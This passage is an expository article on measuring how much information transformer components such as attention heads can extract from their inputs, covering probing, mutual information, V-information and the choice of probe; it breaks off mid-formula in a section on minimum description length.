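# Measuring how much information a neural network component can extract from its inputs

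## Components, representations and three questions about information

A neural network consists of components, each with its own weights and a defined input. A component receives vectors that earlier parts of the network have computed, and its design limits what it can do with them. Researchers can measure how much information a component could obtain from those vectors about some property of the original input, such as the grammar of a sentence. Most research on the inside of networks has instead measured how much information the vectors contain. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) drew this distinction in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* and measured how much information about syntax one kind of component, the attention head, could obtain in three language models.

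The two quantities can differ because a vector may hold information in a form that the next component cannot extract. There is also a gap between what a component could extract and what it does extract once training has fixed its weights.

### How a transformer processes a sentence

The networks in question are transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* and which most language models now use. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Each layer computes an update to every vector and adds it. After any layer, the vector at a given position is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vectors at a given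 layer are that layer's representations, and the next component takes them as input.

A layer has two blocks. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified and without the rescaling step that precedes each block, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ changes as follows:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_n), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

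The attention block takes in vectors from several positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and its output is the sum of theirs. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) applies the same computation to the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, an output layer turns a single final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

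Attention heads are thus the only components with access to more than one token at a time. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one and so can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which. An MLP block or an output layer can respond to other words in the sentence only if an attention head has already copied information about them into its input vector. Pimentel and colleagues chose the attention head as their test case because syntax concerns relations between words.

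### Inside an attention head

A head first decides how much weight to give each position, then collects a weighted mixture of what it finds there. For the weights it uses a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$. Multiplying $x_i$ by $W_Q$ gives a query vector for position $i$, and multiplying $x_j$ by $W_K$ gives a key vector for position $j$. The attention weight from $i$ to $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

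where softmax means raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. The number $d_h$ is the head width, the dimension of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products tend to grow with the width, and very large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from.

Heads are narrow. Vaswani and colleagues set the width at 64, and Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common values. The smaller version of the language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 768 numbers per token and 12 layers with 12 heads each, so each head again has a width of 64. One such head compares two tokens using two 768-by-64 matrices, which have 98,304 weights in all. An unrestricted matrix that scored every pairing of the 768 numbers would need 589,824.

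Take the three tokens "dogs chase cats" and a toy head of width 2. Suppose the query matrix turns "dogs" into the query (1, 1), and the key matrix produces the keys in the table. The weights from "dogs" are then:

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| chase | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.58 |
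| cats | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.28 |

This calculation is possible in BERT because its heads draw on tokens to the left and right. GPT-type models, which generate text from left to right, block every later position, so "dogs" could give weight only to itself.

What the head copies depends on two other matrices, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$. The head adds $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ to the vector at position $i$. If the value path turned the three tokens into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the update for "dogs" would be 0.14 × (1, 0) + 0.58 × (0, 1) + 0.28 × (1, 1), or about (0.42, 0.86). Different value matrices would change this update without changing the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that the query-key path determines which positions a head attends to, while the value path separately determines what it copies from them. A measurement of the query-key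 path therefore covers the information available for choosing positions, but not the information the head could copy from them.

### Probing

The usual way to test whether a representation carries a property is to train a second, much smaller model on it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. The researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs labelled inputs through it (for instance, sentences with each word's part of speech marked), and stores the representations from a chosen layer. The researcher then trains a classifier, called the probe, to predict the labels from the stored vectors, and judges the probe by its score on held-out data, meaning inputs not used in training.

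Belinkov points out that a probe's score, say 87.8, can't be called high or low without a comparison. Common baselines are always guessing the most frequent label and using the same probe on a network with random weights, which often does surprisingly well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of properties that network representations carry.

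Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) used this procedure in *What do your logits know?*. They showed three vision-language models artificial scenes with three to ten objects each and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They trained linear probes to predict other facts about the scene, using 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They kept all questions about an image in the same portion, so every test image was new to the probe.

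For one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer estimated the number of background objects with an average error of 0.60, compared with 2.00 for the baseline. None of the questions were about the background. When the probe received only the two final scores for "yes" and "no", its average error rose to 1.78.

So the count was available inside the model, but very little of it reached those two scores. This does not show whether the model used the count to reach its answer, because probing measures availability and not causal use, as Fedzechkina and colleagues state. Belinkov attributes this limit to the procedure, in which the researcher trains the probe separately from the network and the network's own task plays no role in the probe's score.

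### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Accuracy is a coarse measure of what a probe has found. Information theory offers a finer one, in bits. The entropy of a property $A$ is the average uncertainty about its value:

$$H(A) = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{1}{p(a)}$$

A property with two values, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, has an entropy of 1 bit if both values are equally common. If one value accounts for 90% of cases, guessing that value is usually right, and the entropy is only 0.47 bits.

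Now let the two values be equally common, and let a representation $R$ contain a clue that points to the correct one nine times out of ten, whichever it is. Without the clue the uncertainty is 1 bit. With it, the average uncertainty that remains, which is the conditional entropy $H(A \mid R)$, is 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the difference:

$$I(R;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid R) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

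In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers use the probabilities $q$ that a probe assigns. Cross-entropy is the average of $\log_2 (1/q)$ for the correct value. A probe that gives the indicated value a probability of 0.8 has a cross-entropy of 0.52 bits, which leaves an estimate of 0.48 bits of information. An overconfident probe that gives it 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.68 bits, which leaves an estimate of 0.32. Both probes are right 90% of the time, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

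The average cross-entropy is always at least the conditional entropy, so with a correct value for $H(A)$ and enough test data, a probe can understate the mutual information but not overstate it. Researchers train probes to minimise cross-entropy because a lower value brings the estimate closer to the true amount.

Mutual information places no limit on the computation needed to recover the property. Pimentel and colleagues observe that the relation between a representation and a property can be arbitrarily complex without affecting their mutual information. Because a narrow attention head cannot compute arbitrarily complex relations, they measure V-information, a version of mutual information that counts only what a chosen family of predictors can recover.

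### Dependency trees

Much of the evidence on attention heads concerns one property, the dependency tree of a sentence. In a dependency tree, every word attaches to the word it depends on, except for one, usually the main verb, which attaches to an artificial root. Linguists call the word that another word depends on its head, or "syntactic head" here to avoid confusion with attention heads.

In "small dogs chase cats", "small" attaches to "dogs", "dogs" and "cats" attach to "chase", and "chase" attaches to the root. A full analysis would also name each relation, such as subject or object. Pimentel and colleagues drop these names and use unlabelled trees, which they take from Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated sentences in many languages.

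The standard score is the unlabelled attachment score, the share of words that receive the correct syntactic head. A parser that attached "small" to "chase" and got everything else right would score three out of four, or 75%.

The information in a tree can also be measured in bits. Four words can form 64 different trees of this kind, so if all were equally likely, identifying the correct one would take 6 bits. The figure is lower for real sentences because some trees are more common than others, and it rises with sentence length.

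An attention head assigns a number to every pair of positions, and a tree selects some of those pairs, so the two are easy to compare. In the toy table above, the largest weight for "dogs" is on "chase", which is also its syntactic head. A researcher can check a real attention head for the same pattern across thousands of words, or train a new set of query and key matrices to produce it.

### Three questions

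With these terms in place, it is possible to separate three questions that the word "information" tends to run together:

- **Contained information.** How much does a representation reveal about a property, with no limit on computation?
- **Extractable information.** How much could a particular component obtain from that representation if someone chose its weights for the purpose?
- **Used information.** How much does the component obtain with the weights it has, and does this affect the network's output?

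A component cannot use more information than its architecture allows it to extract, and it cannot extract more than the representation contains. The three amounts can still differ widely, as syntax in BERT shows. Pimentel and colleagues estimate that the representations of an average English sentence contain 31.2 bits about its dependency tree. They trained a new attention head on BERT's seventh layer, with query and key matrices of the same width as BERT's own, and it recovered 28.0 bits, or about 90%. None of the heads BERT learned in its original training produced attention weights that closely resembled a dependency tree, and their attachment scores were well below the new head's.

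BERT may use syntax despite the low scores. Several heads might each handle a few grammatical relations, so no single head would reproduce the whole tree. A high figure for extractable information wouldn't show that BERT uses syntax either, because it is only an upper limit on use. Pimentel and colleagues do not know how close actual use comes to that limit, and they consider how much a model actually extracts to be the more interesting question.

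## Theory: information relative to what a reader can compute

### Why every layer contains the same information

Mutual information cannot distinguish between a network's layers if each layer's representations contain as much information about a property as the sentence itself. Let $S$ be a sentence, $A$ a property of it such as its dependency tree, and $R$ the representations at some layer, which the network computes from $S$ alone. Computing on data cannot raise its mutual information with anything else (the data processing inequality), so $I(R;A) \le I(S;A)$.

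If no two sentences produce the same representations, someone with unlimited computing power could work out $S$ from $R$ by running every possible sentence through the network until one matched. The same inequality then also applies in the other direction, $I(S;A) \le I(R;A)$, so the two amounts are equal. The argument works at any layer and for any property.

Pimentel and colleagues take this equality from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 paper by Pimentel and others. The equality concerns contextual representations, such as BERT's, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. The same paper introduced the maximum information principle, the rule that a probe should be as complex as necessary to extract everything a representation contains. Because the mutual information is constant, Pimentel and colleagues estimate it once per language and compare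 every layer and model with that estimate. If a probe scores higher on one layer than on another, the difference is in how easily the probe can recover the property.

The equality depends on the premise that representations identify the sentence. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers that read text from left to right. The result holds with probability one over the random choice of initial weights.

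The proof treats the network's output as a function of its weights. Softmax, the rescaling step and common activation functions such as GELU are all real-analytic (a power series describes them near every point), so any network made from them is too. For two different prompts, let $h(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their final vectors when the network has weights $\theta$. Because $h$ is also real-analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and randomly drawn weights have probability zero of falling in such a set.

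It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ at the last position, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that pass the last token's embedding and position through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and copy the token from that position.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. A step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten the region into a set of measure zero, such as the set where the prompts collide.

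The theorem concerns the final vector at the last position, but it extends to the full set of vectors at any layer, because if two prompts had identical vectors at layer 5, the remaining layers would compute identical final vectors. The theorem also covers untrained transformers, so their vectors have as much mutual information with a sentence's syntax as those of trained ones.

The proof does not apply to models with rounded weights or non-smooth activation functions, or to BERT, which reads in both directions. It also does not rule out collisions that an engineer creates by hand by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding.

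Computers store numbers with limited precision, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models, counting two vectors as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

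Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered prompts from the vectors with an algorithm called SIPIT. It works from left to right and tries candidates for the next token until one reproduces the observed vector at that position. In GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. SIPIT needs the vectors at every position of a layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone would in principle be enough to recover the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

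Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure is not due to missing information. That is correct for exact vectors, but we can infer little from it about what any component can extract. SIPIT reruns the network up to the chosen layer for each candidate token, which no attention head can do. The result also depends on the absence of noise. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) reports an inversion method that recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean vectors and none from vectors with a particular form of Gaussian noise.

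### V-entropy, V-information and the V-coefficient

A measure that can distinguish between layers has to depend on what the reader can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could break the code, but they are of little use to anyone who can't.

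Xu and colleagues represent the reader by a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, a set of functions the reader may use. Each function $q$ takes an input $r$, or no input (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for every value of the property. The family must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. For any distribution that one of its functions can return, the family must also contain a function that always returns that distribution, with or without an input. Many neural networks meet this condition because setting some weights to zero makes them ignore their input.

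The V-entropy is the lowest average cross-entropy that the family can reach or approach, without the input and with it:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(A \mid \varnothing)}\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{q(A \mid R)}\right]$$

V-information is the difference between them, and the V-coefficient of Pimentel and colleagues divides it by mutual information:

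$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R), \qquad C_{\mathcal{V}} = \frac{I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to A)}{I(R;A)}$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. V-information is zero for any family when $R$ and $A$ are independent. It is never negative, because optional ignorance lets the reader ignore an unhelpful input.

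### A worked example: exclusive or

Suppose we flip two fair coins and record each as −1 or +1. Let $A$ be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. $A$ has an entropy of 1 bit, and the two flips together determine it, so their mutual information with $A$ is 1 bit.

Now let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only linear classifiers. Each classifier computes a score $b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and converts it into a probability that $A = 1$. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

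| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Product $x_1x_2$ | $A$ | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | $b - w_1 - w_2$ |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | $b - w_1 + w_2$ |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | $b + w_1 - w_2$ |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | $b + w_1 + w_2$ |

To predict $A$ well, a linear classifier must give high scores where $A = 1$ and low scores where $A = 0$. But whatever the weights, the two scores for $A = 1$ add up to $2b$, and so do the two scores for $A = 0$, so the average score is the same for both values of $A$. Cross-entropy is convex in the score, so spreading the scores around that average only increases the loss. The best linear classifier therefore gives every row a score of 0, which corresponds to a probability of one half. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as guessing without the input, so the V-information is 0.

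Suppose a layer of the network now computes the product $x_1x_2$ and passes it on. A linear classifier whose score is −5 times the product gives the correct value a probability of 0.993, so its loss is 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as desired, so the V-information is now 1 bit. The layer leaves the mutual information unchanged at 1 bit.

Computing on the input raised the V-information from 0 to 1, so the data processing inequality does not hold for V-information. Decryption also raises V-information in Xu and colleagues' example. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, explains that computing a feature from the input makes existing information more usable without creating any new information. V-information can therefore rise as well as fall from one layer of a network to the next.

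Changing the family can also change the amount of information extracted from the same input. If $x_1$ were in one token's vector and $x_2$ in another's, an attention head could give the pair a score proportional to $x_1x_2$, because it multiplies queries by keys. A linear classifier given both vectors side by side would still extract nothing. So a linear probe could measure 0 bits for a property that attention heads can use.

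### How the measure depends on the reader and the direction

Xu and colleagues found this dependence in methods that aim to remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from a representation by training it until a particular network can no longer predict the attribute. On three datasets, these methods generally reduced V-information about the attribute for the type of network used in training, but left much of it available to other types.

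A reader can also be a person. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) estimated how much the text of Etsy product listings reveals about which products an AI agent picks. For a family based on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the amount was 0.143 bits higher in listings created after the release of ChatGPT. The paper's study of human readers found little or no change in the information people could use.

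V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas mutual information is symmetric. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is believed to be very hard. For a family limited to fast algorithms, the primes therefore hold far more V-information about the product than the product holds about the primes.

An experiment with artificial videos of moving digits resembles the situation with layers. Xu and colleagues made the digits move by fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. They measured V-information with an image-prediction network, PixelCNN++. The values were irregular but were enough to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart, an order that mutual information could not have revealed.

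### Whether V-information can exceed mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues state that mutual information is an upper bound on V-information, which is why they can read the V-coefficient as a share. The bound holds under a condition. The gap between the two quantities has two parts:

$$I(R;A) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to A) = \big[H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R) - H(A \mid R)\big] - \big[H_{\mathcal{V}}(A) - H(A)\big]$$

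Neither bracket can be negative, because no predictor can do better on average than the true probabilities. If the family can express the true frequencies of $A$ without seeing the input, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(A)$ equals $H(A)$, so the second bracket is zero and the bound holds. If it cannot, its guess without the input is worse than the true frequencies, and some of the measured information may come from using the input to correct that guess.

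Suppose a property $A$ has $p(A=1) = 0.9$ and an input reveals its value perfectly. The mutual information is the full entropy of $A$, 0.47 bits. Suppose also that the family can predict only three distributions, with or without an input: 50/50, certainty that $A=0$ and certainty that $A=1$. This family satisfies optional ignorance. Without the input, either certain prediction is sometimes wrong, which gives an infinite loss, so the best prediction is 50/50, with a loss of 1 bit. With the input, the family is certain and correct, so its loss is 0 bits. The V-information is therefore 1 bit and the V-coefficient is 213%.

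Adding the 90/10 distribution to this family would lower the V-information to 0.47 bits. A larger family can therefore have less V-information, although Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family never raises either of the two V-entropies.

The violation can be much larger for numerical properties. Xu and colleagues show that for linear regression with a fixed error variance of one half, V-information in nats equals $R^2$, the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance of the property. If the input and the property are jointly Gaussian, the property's variance is 100 and $R^2$ is 0.5, the V-information is about 72 bits, while the mutual information is 0.5 bits. Measuring the property in centimetres instead of metres would multiply the V-information by 10,000 and leave the mutual information unchanged.

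Most probes for categories satisfy the condition, because a classifier with an adjustable constant for each label can match any label frequencies. A probe for dependency trees may fail to satisfy it. Pimentel and colleagues compute the probability of a tree by multiplying one weight for each link between words, and the frequencies of real trees need not have that form. The bound is therefore an approximation for their family, although the V-coefficients they report are all below 100%.

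### Estimating V-information with a probe

Researchers cannot search a whole family for its best member, so they train a probe instead. Training minimizes cross-entropy over the functions in $\mathcal{V}$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R)$ is defined by the same minimization. The other term in V-information, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(A)$, does not depend on the representations, so training a probe and estimating V-information have the same goal. Pimentel and colleagues credit this equivalence to Hewitt and others (2021).

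The loss on a test set still differs from the true conditional entropy. Pimentel and colleagues split it into four terms:

$$\text{measured loss} = H(A \mid R) + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

The expressivity limit $\varepsilon_1$ is the difference between $H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R)$ and $H(A \mid R)$, which is the extra uncertainty from restricting the probe to the family $\mathcal{V}$. The training shortfall $\varepsilon_2$ arises because the trained probe is not the best member of the family. The test-set error $\varepsilon_3$ comes from measuring on a finite sample, and it can be positive or negative.

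In the earlier example, a noun is equally likely to be singular or plural, and a clue to its grammatical number is right 90% of the time. Suppose the family contains only predictors whose probabilities stay between 0.2 and 0.8. The best of them assigns probability 0.8 to the form the clue indicates. Suppose also that training stops at a predictor that assigns it 0.7, and that the clue happens to be right in only 88% of the test cases.

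| Part of the measured loss | Bits |
|---|---|
| True conditional entropy | 0.469 |
| Expressivity limit | 0.053 |
| Training shortfall | 0.115 |
| Test-set error | 0.024 |
| **Measured loss** | **0.661** |

The V-information of this family is 1 − 0.522 = 0.478 bits, but the estimate is 1 − 0.661 = 0.339 bits. The expressivity limit is the only one of the three errors that is part of the quantity the researcher wants to measure. Better training and a larger test set would reduce the other two.

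A very large family makes the estimate uninformative. As the family grows, the expressivity limit shrinks towards zero and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R)$ approaches $H(A \mid R)$, which is the same at every layer if the representations identify the sentence. Any remaining difference between layers comes mainly from how well training went. Pimentel and colleagues expect this outcome for a family as large as all of BERT, but expect the training shortfall to be small for a family the size of one attention head.

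Large language models used as probes raise the same concern. Frey and Ethayarajh point out that the trained model is not guaranteed to be the best in its family, and that researchers assume it is.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error for a sample of $N$ examples. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, and with logarithms to base $e$,

$$\left|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

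Here $B$ limits the size of the log-probabilities, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples. Both terms typically halve when the sample size quadruples. The guarantee is loose in practice. With 10,000 examples, $B = 10$ and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.8 bits.

The estimate in this theorem uses the same sample to choose the best function and to measure the information. If the family is large, the chosen function can memorise that sample, which makes the estimate too high. A probe scored on held-out data tends to give an estimate that is too low, because a large family can lead to poor training.

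Mutual information is even harder to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions. Xu and colleagues note that estimates from one common estimator, CPC, cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024 examples. The variance of another estimator, NWJ, grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

V-information is an average over cases. Frey and Ethayarajh use a pointwise version, which measures a single case by comparing the probability that the best predictor assigns to the correct value with and without the input. In the noun example, a correct clue raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and contributes 0.68 bits. A misleading clue lowers it to 0.2 and contributes −1.32 bits. Their average, weighted by 0.9 and 0.1, is the family's 0.478 bits.

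### Information beyond a baseline

A researcher may want to know what a layer adds to an earlier one. Hewitt and others addressed this in *Conditional Probing* (2021) with a conditional form of V-information, which measures what a family can extract from $R$ about $A$ beyond what it can extract from a baseline $W$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to A \mid W) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid W) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid R, W)$$

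In the XOR example, let $W$ be the two coin flips and $R$ their product. The conditional mutual information is 0 because the flips determine the product. For linear classifiers, the conditional V-information is 1 bit, the amount the layer made available to them.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses the conditional measure to define two kinds of similarity between representations. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds information about the answer once the other is known, and representationally similar if neither adds information about the input once the other is known. Under mutual information, all layers of an injective network are representationally similar, because each one identifies the input. The paper therefore restates both definitions for a restricted family.

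Almudévar and Ortega use model stitching to measure functional similarity. A researcher trains a small map, the stitcher, from one network's representation to another's and feeds the result to the second network's remaining layers. If the second network's loss is 0.5 bits with its own representation and 0.8 bits with the best stitched one, the increase is 0.3 bits. They prove that this increase, or zero if the loss does not rise, equals a conditional V-information. The family V consists of the second network's remaining layers, used alone or with any permitted stitcher.

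They make a stronger claim for unrestricted stitchers, that two representations are functionally similar if and only if each can replace the other without loss. The "if" direction is false. Suppose two representations are independent noisy copies of a fair bit, each correct 90% of the time. Either can replace the other without loss, since each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bit. But knowing both leaves only 0.26 bits, so each adds 0.21 bits to the other. Equal losses show that two representations hold the same amount of information, but not necessarily the same information. The result for restricted families avoids this counterexample only because each predictor in them reads just one of the two representations.

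The link to representational similarity also depends on an assumption. Almudévar and Ortega measure the similarity of two representations by how much of the variance in one a map from the other can explain, taking the lower value of the two directions. They derive this score from conditional V-information by dropping a term for the uncertainty about a representation that remains when the input is known. That term is zero only if the family can compute the network's layers, which a linear family cannot do. The score is a reasonable measure of how well one layer predicts another, but for simple families it is not strictly a conditional V-information.

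Almudévar and Ortega's experiments covered 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. They attribute this to information lost in non-invertible layers. A stitcher too simple to recover information that is still present would produce the same asymmetry, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Similarity rose in every pair as the allowed maps expanded from rotations to rotations with scaling, and then to unrestricted linear maps with an offset. This was mathematically guaranteed because each family contains the one before it and the variance in the denominator stays fixed.

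Their comparison with established similarity measures is more informative because its outcome wasn't guaranteed. For networks made only of MLP layers, their score under rotation and scaling accounted for 94% of the variation in centred kernel alignment, 91% in representational similarity analysis and 65% in SVCCA. Layers with high representational similarity also had high functional similarity, but layers often served a task equally well while differing in other respects.

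Almudévar and Ortega did not test transformers, and they compared only networks of the same general type. Their framework provides no universal measure of similarity. Anyone who compares two layers must first choose $\mathcal{V}$. Almudévar and Ortega recommend basing that choice on the capacity and constraints of the intended application.

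## Four principles for choosing a probe

Choosing a predictive family means choosing the probe's architecture, and researchers have disagreed about how to choose it since at least 2016. Pimentel and colleagues sort the positions into four principles, which differ over what a probe is for.

### Linear probes

The linearity principle is that probes should be linear. It is based on an argument in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). The last layer of a neural network classifier is a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to turn the input into vectors that a linear classifier can separate into the right classes. A linear probe on an earlier layer measures how well a linear classifier can already separate the classes there. In Alain and Bengio's experiments, linear separability rose steadily with depth, which they attribute entirely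 to the linear last layer.

The argument is strong for the labels a network learns to predict and for the vectors its output layer takes as input, but much weaker elsewhere. A language model's output layer predicts tokens, and training the model does not require its middle layers to make syntax linearly separable. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) credits a similar objection to Saphra and Lopez (2019), who criticised the indiscriminate use of simple probes. In the XOR example above, a linear probe found no information about the answer, even though the input fully determined it.

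### Probes as strong as necessary

Pimentel and others proposed the maximum information principle in 2020. Under this principle, any limit on the probe is a source of error, because the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of what a representation contains.

The main objection comes from the same paper, in which Pimentel and others concluded that looking for syntax in contextual representations is "nonsensical" under their own definition. These representations contain as much information about a property as the sentence itself, so researchers know the answer before they train a probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues agree, and add that searching for the most accurate probe is just research on part-of-speech tagging or parsing.

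### Probes as simple as possible

A probe with enough capacity and training data can learn a task by itself, provided the representation preserves the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses control tasks to examine how much of a probe's score comes from such learning. These tasks keep the inputs and the set of possible answers but replace the true answers with random ones.

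The control task for part-of-speech tagging randomly assigns one of 45 tags to each distinct word. If "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, every "dog" in the corpus counts as an adverb. The control task for syntactic heads randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules, which always attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Since the answers are unrelated to grammar, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its answer. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

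Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks instead of attention heads. The bilinear probe in the table scores each pair of words by multiplying one word's vector by a matrix and taking the dot product of the result with the other word's vector.

| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
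| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Syntactic head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Syntactic head | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Syntactic head | The same MLP with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the large MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but 21.5 points less selective. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time, did not reliably help. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that score high on the real task and low on the control task. Pimentel and colleagues classify this as an easy-extraction principle, meaning that probes should be as simple as possible without losing performance.

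Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe predicted part-of-speech tags slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, which helps with tagging, and that it may not represent parts of speech any better.

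This explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that only the probe can learn a control task. From the figures they report, the same linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with an untrained network, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. The score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. A representation that identifies words also carries any labelling that depends only on words, including a random one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the same objection. It prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier, and this method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective method in the study, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

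Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy. Researchers can also design them to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right result when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

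### Counting the effort

Selectivity compares two accuracies. Other researchers have tried to measure the effort behind a single score.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a problem of sending labels to someone who already has the representations. In their online code, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With $K$ possible labels, $S$ blocks, and a probe $p_{\theta_i}$ trained on the first $i$ of them, the total length is

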